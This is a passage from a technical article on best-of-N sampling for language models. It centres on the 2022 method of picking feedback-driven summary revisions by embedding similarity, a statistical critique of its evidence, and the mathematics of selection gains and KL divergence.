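# Best-of-N sampling with a similarity-based scorer: choosing among revisions by their closeness to feedback

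## Sampling several outputs and scoring them

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better text from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt N times to produce N candidates, a scoring function (the scorer) gives each candidate a number, and the user keeps the one with the highest number.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues used the method to choose among revisions in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). They wrote critical feedback on a model's summary, had the model use the feedback to write 20 revisions (called "refinements" in both papers discussed here), and kept the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, as measured by a second model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used a larger and more varied set of feedback and found that this rule did no better than picking a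 revision at random.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A separate procedure, the decoding strategy, uses the model's probabilities to choose the tokens.

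Searching for the most probable text gives the same output on every run, and it works badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and ran a beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step. The output soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so the repetition reinforces itself.

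The alternative is to draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Two runs then diverge at the first token where the draws differ, and each later token is drawn given different preceding text. But the full vocabulary includes tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability, and together they are drawn often enough to turn a long text into nonsense.

Two adjustments keep this in check. The first is temperature. Before the probabilities exist, the model computes a raw score $u_k$ for each token $k$, and the temperature $t$ divides these scores on their way to becoming probabilities:

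$$p_k = \frac{\exp(u_k/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Suppose two tokens have raw scores that differ by 1. At $t = 1$, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at $t = 0.5$ it is about 7.4 times as likely. As $t$ approaches zero, its probability of being chosen over the other approaches 1. The other adjustment is nucleus or top-p sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and $p$ is 0.9, the first three are kept because they add up to 0.95, and the last is discarded. The set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability and larger when it is spread over many.

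For best-of-N, these settings involve a trade-off. Holtzman and colleagues note that lowering the temperature tends to improve a single output but reduces diversity, and at a temperature of zero all N candidates would be identical. In practice, researchers therefore choose settings between the extremes. Scheurer's team used nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ in 2022. *REWIND* (2026) drew ten responses per question at a temperature of 1.0, with $p$ between 0.90 and 1.0 depending on the model. There may be no single best value. According to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), some problems call for nearly deterministic output and others for more exploration, which is an argument for mixing temperatures within one batch of candidates.

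### Choosing the highest score

The formal definition is short. Given a prompt $x$, draw $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ independently from the model, compute a score $s(x, y_i)$ for each, and return $y_{i^*}$, where

$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le N} s(x, y_i)$$

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-N sampling this way, with a reward model as the scorer. It notes that a larger N raises the expected score but takes more computation, and that each additional candidate raises the expected score less than the one before. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all, or taking their logarithms if they are positive, doesn't change which candidate is chosen.

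The natural baseline is to pick one of the same N candidates at random. Since the candidates are independent draws from one model, a random pick among 20 is on average exactly as good as a single output. Any improvement of best-of-N over this baseline must therefore come from the scorer.

The user wants quality, but measuring it takes time because a person has to read each candidate carefully. The scorer instead supplies a proxy score, a number that is easier to obtain and stands in for quality. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-N sampling, OpenAI connected this with Goodhart's law, the warning from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The post used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to express how strongly a selection rule optimizes the proxy. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs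 from the original model's. It is zero for random selection and grows only logarithmically with N.

### Comparisons, reward models and win rates

The usual scorer in this literature is a reward model, which researchers train on human preferences so that it predicts how good an output is. The raw material is a large set of comparisons: a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs a single number $r$, and trained it to minimise

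$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all the comparisons. This amounts to assuming the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that people prefer one item to another depends only on the gap between their hidden scores. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of judgements go to the higher-scoring text. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward and never its absolute level. Best-of-N does not suffer from this, because it compares candidates for one prompt only.

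Comparisons are also a way to evaluate the finished method. The win rate is how often evaluators prefer one method's output to another's, with a tie counted as half a win. If they prefer method A on 60 prompts out of 100, prefer B on 30 and see no difference on 10, A's win rate is 65%. Two equally good methods come out at 50%. With only 100 prompts, the standard error around that figure is about five points, so a measured 54% would be weak evidence that A is better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the win rate is often a more meaningful target than average reward. They say that if people only report which of two texts they prefer, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists.

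Best-of-N sampling with a reward model dates back at least to 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues used it to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled N summaries of each post at a temperature of 0.7 and kept the one with the highest reward. They described this as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, which updates the model itself to earn a higher reward. They built versions with N from 8 to 512 and sent some of the winning summaries to their labellers, whose judgements helped train the next reward model.

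Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a prominent early demonstration of the method in *WebGPT*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and kept the one that their reward model ranked first. Evaluators preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Nakano's team suspected that web access partly explained the difference, since a model with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and the reward model can then judge the results with hindsight. The advantage over reinforcement learning may therefore be smaller for a plain writing task.

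Sriraman and Block call best-of-N sampling widely used, as does *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which names reward models and language-model judges (models prompted to assess an output) as two common scorers. Researchers now apply the method to agents as well. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), one language model proposes several possible actions at each turn of a long task and another picks among them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says that more candidates lead to better answers only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

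### Feedback in words

A comparison of two outputs is quick to make and easy to train on, but it carries little information and leaves out the reason for the preference. It provides at most one bit, and less in practice because people make mistakes and disagree. When Scheurer and colleagues checked their annotators on ten posts in 2023, the annotators' choices matched the researchers' own 81% of the time. If the researchers' choices count as correct, a label with that error rate provides about 0.3 bits.

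Written feedback includes the reason for a judgment. One summary from the 2022 experiments contained only the question of whether the author should ask her "committed boyfriend" if he had lied about visiting an old flame. The critic wanted the word "committed" removed, and wanted the summary to mention that the suspected visit came about four months into the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it while drunk, and that he had lied before. A comparison could have recorded, at most, that another summary was better. This is what Scheurer and colleagues meant when they said that language feedback conveys more information per human evaluation.

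Feedback that conveys more information per evaluation may not convey more per minute, and the 2023 data allow a rough check. Annotators took 61.5 seconds on average to make a comparison and 182.5 seconds to write a piece of feedback, which averaged about 20 tokens. A critique therefore has to convey as much information as about three comparisons to be equally efficient. This is easy to achieve, since identifying one missing fact among the dozens in a post already takes several bits. Critiques save much less time over having annotators write the summaries themselves, because an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds, only 13 more than a critique. Unlike a comparison, a critique also isn't yet a training label. It first has to be turned into a better text, and if a model does this by producing many revisions, something else has to choose among them.

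### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The 2022 method used embeddings to make that choice. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu et al., 2022) introduced the family of models that Scheurer's team used. Each is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It processes a text with a marker added at each end, and its internal state at the closing marker becomes the embedding. The smallest model produces 1,024 numbers per text and the largest produces 12,288.

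Contrastive training makes these similarity scores meaningful. Neelakantan's team started from existing GPT models and collected pairs of passages that appeared next to each other on the internet. For each batch of M pairs, the model computes the similarity of every first passage to every second passage. This gives an M-by-M grid, with the scores for the true pairs on the diagonal. Training raises each diagonal score relative to the other M−1 scores in its row and the other M−1 in its column.

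Large batches help because they are more likely to contain non-matching texts that are hard to tell from the true match. For the smallest model, increasing the batch size from 1,536 to 12,288 raised a standard search score from 71.4 to 84.7. The model learns which texts belong together, which on the open web presumably depends a great deal on subject matter. Its training includes no labels for writing quality or accuracy.

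The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

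Three invented embeddings with three entries each are enough to see it work. Let the critique be $f = (2, 1, 2)$, revision A be $(1, 2, 2)$ and revision B be $(0, 3, 4)$. The length of $f$ is $\sqrt{4 + 1 + 4} = 3$. A also has length 3, and B has length $\sqrt{0 + 9 + 16} = 5$. Then

$$\text{sim}(f, A) = \frac{2 + 2 + 4}{3 \times 3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{sim}(f, B) = \frac{0 + 3 + 8}{3 \times 5} = \frac{11}{15} \approx 0.73$$

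B has the larger numerator, 11 against 8, but only because its embedding vector is longer, and the division removes that advantage. Best-of-2 with this scorer therefore keeps A. A revision that merely copied the critique would have scored 1 and beaten both.

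## The 2022 method: choosing the revision most similar to the feedback

Scheurer's team built the method to produce training data. They wanted to train a model to write a good summary at the first attempt, and they had 100 pieces of written feedback. They used a language model to turn each piece into an improved summary for the new model to learn from. They presented the work at a workshop, and it later grew into a journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024). The article describes the earlier work as "non-archival", meaning that it was not a formal publication, and it is best read as a pilot.

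### From a Reddit post to a training example

The texts came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two. Stiennon and colleagues had already built a dataset of about 123,000 such posts, keeping only those whose TL;DR was 24 to 48 tokens long. The TL;DRs provided human summaries for comparison.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, wrote an initial summary of each post. Two members of the team then read the post and the summary and wrote the feedback. Their own annotation instructions told them to mention how the summary could be improved, which mattered a good deal.

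Next, the model received the post, the initial summary and the feedback in one prompt, with the instruction that the new summary should above all incorporate the feedback. It wrote 20 revisions of up to 48 tokens each. Some reached that limit mid-sentence, and the team deleted the unfinished endings.

To choose among the 20, the team computed an embedding $E(f)$ of the feedback $f$ and an embedding $E(y_i)$ of each revision, and kept the revision with the highest cosine similarity:

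$$y^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le 20} \text{sim}\big(E(f), E(y_i)\big)$$

The scorer compares each revision only with the critique, not with the post or the initial summary. The initial summary also isn't one of the candidates, so a revision replaces it even when all 20 revisions are worse.

The last step was fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small set of examples of the desired behaviour. The team fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on the 100 posts $x_j$ and their chosen revisions $y_j^*$, adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

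$$\sum_{j=1}^{100} \log p_\theta(y_j^* \mid x_j)$$

They also gave a small weight, 0.01, to predicting the prompt. This objective doesn't include the feedback. The model learns to produce the improved summary directly from the post, so nobody has to write a critique when the finished model is in use. Because there were so few examples, the team chose the learning rate by five-fold cross-validation. They split the 100 examples into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. Then they trained on all 100.

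The method depends on a model that can act on a critique, and the team chose GPT-3's largest size because smaller ones could not. They had tested this on an artificial task in which the model had to delete one to three specified offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced the exact correct sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

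That threshold applied to the models of 2022. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a large model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions, then asked it and a small model to improve the answers. The small model, with 8 billion parameters, fixed the planted error 77.9% of the time with feedback and 42.7% without it. The large model fixed it 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) told models which checklist items their answers had failed to satisfy, and most of the large ones satisfied over 90% of the items within five turns. The same models hardly improved when they had to find the faults themselves. *Feedback Friction* (2025), however, describes a persistent resistance to feedback even in large models such as Claude 3.7, and various sampling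 strategies reduced this resistance only modestly. Still, a team repeating the 2022 experiment today could use a far smaller model for the revisions.

### Why similarity to the feedback seemed a reasonable guide

Although a critique and a summary are different kinds of text, similarity between them can help identify a good revision because the team's feedback often described what the ideal text would look like. If a critic writes that the summary should mention that the boyfriend has lied before, the critique already contains the missing content, and a revision that adds it moves closer to the critique in meaning. A critique that only points out a flaw, such as "this leaves out the ending", does not resemble a summary that includes the ending.

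The 2022 paper prints the summaries for ten randomly chosen posts, and one example shows the mechanism well. In that post, a woman's boyfriend has invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. The initial summary included that she felt weird about it because she didn't want to imply that she would become their daughter one day, and it ended with her asking whether this was too soon or she was overthinking it.

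The critic called this mostly correct but wanted it to add that the woman felt uneasy partly because the relationship was just starting and the couple hadn't yet talked about a future together. The critic also wanted it to mention that her boyfriend had invited her partly because she couldn't spend the day with her own mother.

The revision closest to the feedback says that the poster feels weird about the visit because "they haven't talked about a future together yet", a phrase taken word for word from the feedback, and adds that she can't spend Mother's Day with her own mom. It covers both of the critic's points, at least in outline. The randomly picked revision says only that the couple "haven't talked about their relationship yet" and leaves out her mother. It also includes advice the critic did not want, telling her to accept because the visit will be a good opportunity to get to know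 the parents.

Word overlap gives a rough idea of why the scorer would prefer the first of these texts. Of its 33 words, 28 also occur in the feedback, compared with 24 of the 38 words in the randomly picked revision. Most of that revision's unmatched words are in the unwanted advice. The scorer compares embeddings, which can be similar for texts that share meaning but few words. In this example, the first text is closer to the feedback in both wording and meaning.

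The chosen revision also drops her question and no longer says that the boyfriend invited her, although the critic had found no fault with either. The similarity score does little to reward keeping material that the critic had no reason to mention.

Two of the other examples give weaker support for the method. In the "committed boyfriend" example, both the chosen and the random revision drop the word "committed" and supply the missing background, so selection made no visible difference. In another, a 19-year-old woman is frustrated with a man who doesn't want anything serious. The critic wanted the summary to say that they had been together for seven months, that he didn't want sex, and that she thought she was in love. Neither revision contains any of these facts. Either none of the 20 candidates had them, in which case no scorer could have helped, or the scorer passed over a candidate that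 did.

### The results

To evaluate the revisions, two members of the team who had not written any feedback ranked five summaries of each post from best to worst, with ties allowed. Scheurer and colleagues restated the resulting win rates in 2023, with standard errors:

| Summary | Win rate against the initial summary |
|---|---|
| Revision closest to the feedback | 67.0 ± 3.1% |
| Random revision written with feedback | 60.5 ± 3.0% |
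| Revision written without feedback | 50.3 ± 2.6% |
| Poster's own TL;DR | 60.8 ± 3.4% |

In the table, showing the model the feedback added 10.2 points over revision without feedback, and choosing by similarity added another 6.5. Without feedback, the model often returned the initial summary unchanged, which counts as a tie, so its score of 50.3% doesn't mean that revision helped as often as it hurt. For the Mother's Day post, the model without feedback only changed one capital letter and added a comma.

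Another member of the team checked whether the chosen revisions followed the feedback. Of these, 72% incorporated at least one point, so more than a quarter incorporated none, even though each was chosen from 20 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of incorporating a point, at least one of the 20 would do so about 99% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the model almost never incorporated some critiques, or that the scorer passed over revisions that did, but the 72% figure isn't enough to tell which.

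The benefit of feedback also varied with the quality of the initial summary. When the initial summary ranked fourth of the five, revisions written with feedback beat it 83.0% of the time, against 49.0% for revisions written without. When it ranked second, revisions with feedback beat it 7.8% of the time, against 31.25% for those without. The team attributes this to bad summaries leaving more room for improvement.

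That is plausible, but much of the pattern follows from grouping the posts by the initial summary's rank, which comes from the same rankings as the win rates. A summary in fourth place has lost to three of its four rivals, so the rivals' win rates must average 75%. For a summary in second place, they must average 25%. The grouping also produces part of the gap between the methods. Two of the four rivals were revisions written with feedback, and if both beat the initial summary, it can't have come second. Looking only at posts where it came second therefore removes many of the cases in which feedback worked. It would have been fairer to group the posts by a separate rating of the initial summaries, made before anyone saw the revisions.

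In the main result, one member of the team compared the fine-tuned model's summaries with the posters' own TL;DRs, and the model's won 51.0 ± 5.0% of the time. The team described this as roughly human-level summarisation from only 100 samples of feedback. The model also did better than a copy of GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on the 100 initial summaries, and both did better than InstructGPT.

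### How high the human bar was

A win rate of 51% with a standard error of 5 points is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 61%. The human summaries were TL;DRs that Reddit users wrote quickly at the end of their posts. The one for the Mother's Day post, for example, ends "but I feel uncomfortable too soon?"

Models had reached this level before. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model with only 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons, and their labellers preferred its summaries to the TL;DRs 61% of the time. That model needed tens of thousands of comparisons. The 2022 method reached parity using far fewer labels, just 100 critiques, though with a model more than a hundred times as large.

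For the 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues paid experienced annotators to write summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit ones 72% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a system that beats the Reddit summaries 51% of the time would beat the commissioned ones only about 29% of the time. The choice of reference still matters with far better models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on harder material such as very long documents and European legal texts. Human evaluators ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

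The 2022 table gives another reason not to credit the similarity scorer with the headline result. Randomly picked revisions beat the initial summaries 60.5% of the time, and the human-written TL;DRs did so 60.8% of the time. By this indirect comparison, revisions were about as good as the human references even without any selection.

### How much the scorer contributed

The case for similarity rests on the 6.5 points between 67.0% and 60.5%. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the standard error of the difference is

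$$\sqrt{3.1^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 4.3$$

so the gain is about 1.5 standard errors. A gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, would turn up about 13% of the time if the scorer were useless. By the same calculation, the gain from showing the model the feedback is about 2.6 standard errors. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that feedback helped and only weak evidence that the choice among revisions did.

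Assuming that the errors in the two win rates are independent is probably too pessimistic. The evaluators ranked both kinds of revision for the same posts and against the same initial summaries, and a very poor initial summary makes both likely to win. This shared variation cancels out when one win rate is subtracted from the other. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 3.1 points and the gain would be 2.1 standard errors, which most researchers would take seriously. The proper test is to count how often the chosen revision ranked above the random one for the same post. Scheurer's team had the rankings to do this, but it can't be done from the win rates against the initial summaries.

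The feedback suited the scorer unusually well, so more data of the same kind would not have settled whether the scorer works in general. Members of the team that designed the method wrote the feedback and were instructed to mention how to improve each summary, which makes a critique read like a description of the improved summary. In *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a later blog post about their work, the team recalls that similarity "worked particularly well" because they wrote the feedback themselves and often included specific points about how to improve an output. With feedback from 31 hired annotators in 2023, the scorer's advantage over a random pick disappeared.

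Team members also did all the judging. Different people wrote the feedback and ranked the revisions, which was sensible because a critic would naturally favour a revision that followed their own advice. But the judges still knew what their project was trying to show. Someone familiar with the method may also recognise a revision that echoes a critique. For example, both of the Mother's Day revisions written with feedback begin with "The original poster", which is how a critic refers to the author of a post, while the initial summary is in the first person. Such recognition is less likely to bias the comparison between chosen and random revisions, because both kinds came from the same prompt.

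The fine-tuned model's result is even weaker evidence about selection. Comparing it with its baseline, the model fine-tuned on initial summaries, measures the combined effect of improving the summaries with feedback and choosing among the revisions with the scorer. To separate these effects, the team would have had to fine-tune a third model on 100 randomly chosen revisions, which they didn't do.

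The test set of 100 posts was too small for that comparison. At that size, the difference between two models' win rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so the third model would have had to trail by about 14 points for the gap to reach two standard errors. Selection had improved the training summaries by 6.5 points at most, and a model trained on them could easily gain less. Even if it gained the full 6.5 points, the gap would reach two standard errors only with nearly 500 test posts.

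## How much selection can gain over a random pick

The 2022 experiment was too small to show whether choosing by similarity helped. Probability theory can't settle that question, but we can use it to calculate how much a scorer of known accuracy should gain over a random pick. This gain depends on the number of candidates, how much they vary in quality, and how strongly their scores correlate with quality.

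### The gain in one formula

Take all the outputs that a model might write for one prompt, and suppose that their scores and true qualities are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and average quality changes in a straight line with the score. Let $\mu$ be the mean quality, $s$ its standard deviation and $r$ the correlation between score and quality. If candidate $i$'s score lies $z_i$ standard deviations above the average score, its quality is

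$$q_i = \mu + r s z_i + e_i$$

The last term is the part of quality that the score doesn't capture. It averages zero and is independent of $z_i$.

Best-of-N keeps the candidate with the largest $z_i$. The choice takes no account of $e_i$, so this term still averages zero for the chosen candidate. A random pick has an expected quality of $\mu$, and the expected gain over it is therefore

$$G_N = r \, s \, m_N$$

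where $m_N$ is the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The result is an old one in statistics. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits it to David and Galambos and applies it to fast searches through large sets of vectors.

There is no simple general formula for $m_N$, but a computer can evaluate it from an integral, which is a special case of one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

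$$m_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, \varphi(x) \, dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the density of one candidate's score at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that the other N−1 scores all fall below $x$. The factor N appears because any of the candidates could have the highest score. A table from the University of Washington lists 1.16 for N = 5 and 1.87 for N = 20, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 2.51 for N = 100. If evaluators mark summaries out of ten, the candidates for one post have a standard deviation of one point, and $r$ is 0.3, then best-of-20 gains 0.3 × 1 × 1.87, or about 0.56 points.

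When $r = 0$, selection gains nothing on average, however many candidates there are, because the scores are unrelated to quality. A negative $r$ makes selection worse than a random pick, and the loss grows with the number of candidates. At $r = -0.2$, the expected loss is $0.37s$ with 20 candidates and $0.50s$ with 100.

Returns also diminish quickly. Going from one candidate to five adds 1.16 to $m_N$, the next 15 candidates add 0.70, and the 80 after that add only 0.64. For large N, $m_N$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. Improving the scorer can therefore increase the gain far more than enlarging the pool. A scorer with $r = 0.6$ gains as much from 5 candidates as one with $r = 0.3$ gains from about 61.

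Both $r$ and $s$ describe the candidates for a single prompt. A scorer may correlate well with quality across a dataset merely because it gives low scores to every summary of a confusing post, which doesn't help it choose between two summaries of the same post. Lower temperatures shrink $s$, so selection can gain less.

The gain is an average, and individual choices vary widely around it. The variance of the chosen candidate's quality is at least $s^2(1 - r^2)$. At $r = 0.3$, the standard deviation is at least $0.95s$, almost the same as for a random pick, so detecting a weak scorer's contribution takes many prompts.

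### Without the bell curves

Quality in real text need not follow a normal distribution, but a more general version of the formula works with ranks. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible outputs that score below a given one. For a random candidate, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of N candidates it has density $N u^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs at position $u$, the expected quality of the chosen one is

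$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u) \, N u^{N-1} \, du$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Whether or Where?* to argue that the usual tests of reward models measure accuracy over the wrong range of scores. At N = 64, nearly half of winners come from the top 1% of scores, while benchmark accuracy is an average over the whole range. Two scorers with the same overall correlation can therefore produce different gains if one is more reliable among the candidates it scores highest. As long as $Q(u)$ keeps rising, adding candidates never lowers expected quality. If $Q(u)$ falls near $u = 1$, expected quality can fall at large N, as a later section discusses.

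Comparing ranks also gives an upper limit on how often best-of-N can beat a single random output. Suppose N+1 outputs are drawn, with best-of-N choosing from N of them and the remaining one serving as its opponent. If the scorer ranks outputs exactly as the judge does, best-of-N wins whenever the best of the N+1 is among its N, which has probability $N/(N+1)$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is an upper bound and that ties lower the true figure. At N = 20, a perfect scorer would beat a fresh output about 95% of the time.

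### How far selection moves the distribution

For best-of-N, the usual formula for the KL divergence between the chosen outputs and the model's ordinary ones, with natural logarithms, is

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula follows from the density above. KL divergence is the average, over chosen outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability after selection and its probability before. At position $u$ this ratio is $N u^{N-1}$, and its logarithm is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. For the winner of N candidates, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, and substituting this gives the formula.

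OpenAI's 2022 post roughly explains why the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original distribution is close to $\log N$. Best-of-N is similar to keeping only the top 1/N of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of exactly $\log N$. Best-of-N's divergence is a little lower because its winner sometimes falls below the top 1/N, and the difference approaches one nat as N grows.

| N | Expected maximum $m_N$ | KL (nats) | $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ |
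|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.69 |
| 60,000 | about 4.3 | 10.0 | 4.47 |

The last column gives the upper limit on what any method could gain, in standard deviations of quality, by moving the distribution that far. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the average reward can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ if the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. (The proof also covers other distributions with similarly thin tails, for which $\sigma$ is a slightly different measure of spread.) Best-of-N with a perfect scorer reaches more than 90% of this limit in every row, so no other way of shifting the distribution could do much better at the same KL.

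The KL divergence formula depends only on N, not on the scorer's accuracy, so a large divergence is not evidence of a large gain. Picking the alphabetically last of 20 summaries moves the distribution by about 2.05 nats, as far as a perfect scorer would, but presumably doesn't give better summaries than a random pick.

The bottom row of the table comes from a comparison in OpenAI's post. On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality started to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach 10 nats, so it is suitable only for mild optimisation. But best-of-N needs fewer nats to get the same result. Stiennon and colleagues found that at equal average reward, labellers judged the outputs of both methods to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further from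 its starting point.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues gave the KL formula as exact in a 2020 footnote, and many papers repeated it, including, according to Beirami and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Scheurer's team. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is not exact, using a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad output only if all N candidates are bad, which has probability $1/2^N$. At N = 5, the true KL divergence is 0.55 nats, but the formula gives 0.81. As N grows, the true value levels off at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula's value grows without limit.

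The derivation fails here because it assumes each candidate has its own position $u$. If a model can write the same text twice, that text occupies a range of positions, and drawing it again changes nothing. Mroueh explains the inequality using the data processing inequality, under which passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the divergence between them. The formula is exact for the N continuous scores in the idealised problem. Converting these scores to texts can merge some of them, which can lower the divergence but not raise it.

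The error depends on how concentrated the model's outputs are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With 20 candidates and no text more likely than one in a million, the overshoot is less than 0.001 nats. Long, varied outputs usually meet that condition, but short factual answers don't. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the researchers found the formula loose even at N of about 20. It should also be loose for the revisions that GPT-3 wrote without feedback in 2022, since the model often returned the initial summary unchanged.

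The error is fairly harmless for published results. A graph that plots quality against the formula's KL overstates how far best-of-N moved from the original model, so the real trade-off is at least as good as the one plotted.

### Measuring the gain from one pool of samples

Measuring how quality changes with N takes many outputs if each N needs a separate experiment, since a single run of best-of-64 uses 64 outputs to produce one chosen answer. In an appendix to *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues described an estimator that reuses outputs. It draws one pool of P outputs for a prompt and averages the quality of the best-of-N choice over every subset of N outputs. Each subset is a valid run of best-of-N because its members are independent draws from the model, so the average is an unbiased estimate.

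Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest, and let $v_i$ be the true quality of the output in position $i$. This output wins a subset exactly when the other N−1 members all come from the $i-1$ outputs below it. Counting those cases gives

$$\hat{V}_N = \sum_{i=N}^{P} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{P}{N}} \, v_i$$

Take a pool of five outputs, with invented quality marks:

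| Position by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Subsets of two won (out of 10) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Subsets of three won (out of 10) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A random pick has an average quality of 5.2. For best-of-2 the estimate is (1×5 + 2×4 + 3×8 + 4×6)/10 = 6.1, and for best-of-3 it is (1×4 + 3×8 + 6×6)/10 = 6.4. Best-of-4 also comes to 6.4, and best-of-5 drops to 6.0 because it always picks the top-scoring output, which isn't the best one. Researchers can't tell from a single pool whether such a drop is bad luck or a real fall in quality, so they average the estimates over many prompts.

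The subsets overlap, so ten of them provide much less information than ten separate experiments. The estimate is least reliable when N is close to P, and there is none for N above P. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve past the size of the pool, because faults confined to the top 1% of scores have little effect until N approaches 100.

The estimator also needs a measure of true quality for every output in the pool. Nakano's team used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, because the first might have been over-optimised and so overrate the outputs it chose. The estimator's predictions matched human preferences well up to N = 64, though the team expected them to be too optimistic at larger N. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* counts subsets in the same way, but measures each response by its reward rank within the pool.

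Scheurer's team could have used this estimator in 2022. With 2,000 quality ratings, one for each of the 20 revisions of the 100 summaries, they could have plotted the whole curve from N = 1 to N = 20. The curve should rise if the scorer is useful. Their evaluators ranked only two revisions written with feedback for each post.

### How preference data limits the gain

The correlation $r$ has so far been a given. For a reward model it depends on the training data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much gain a given amount of data can support. They found that the attainable gain grows as

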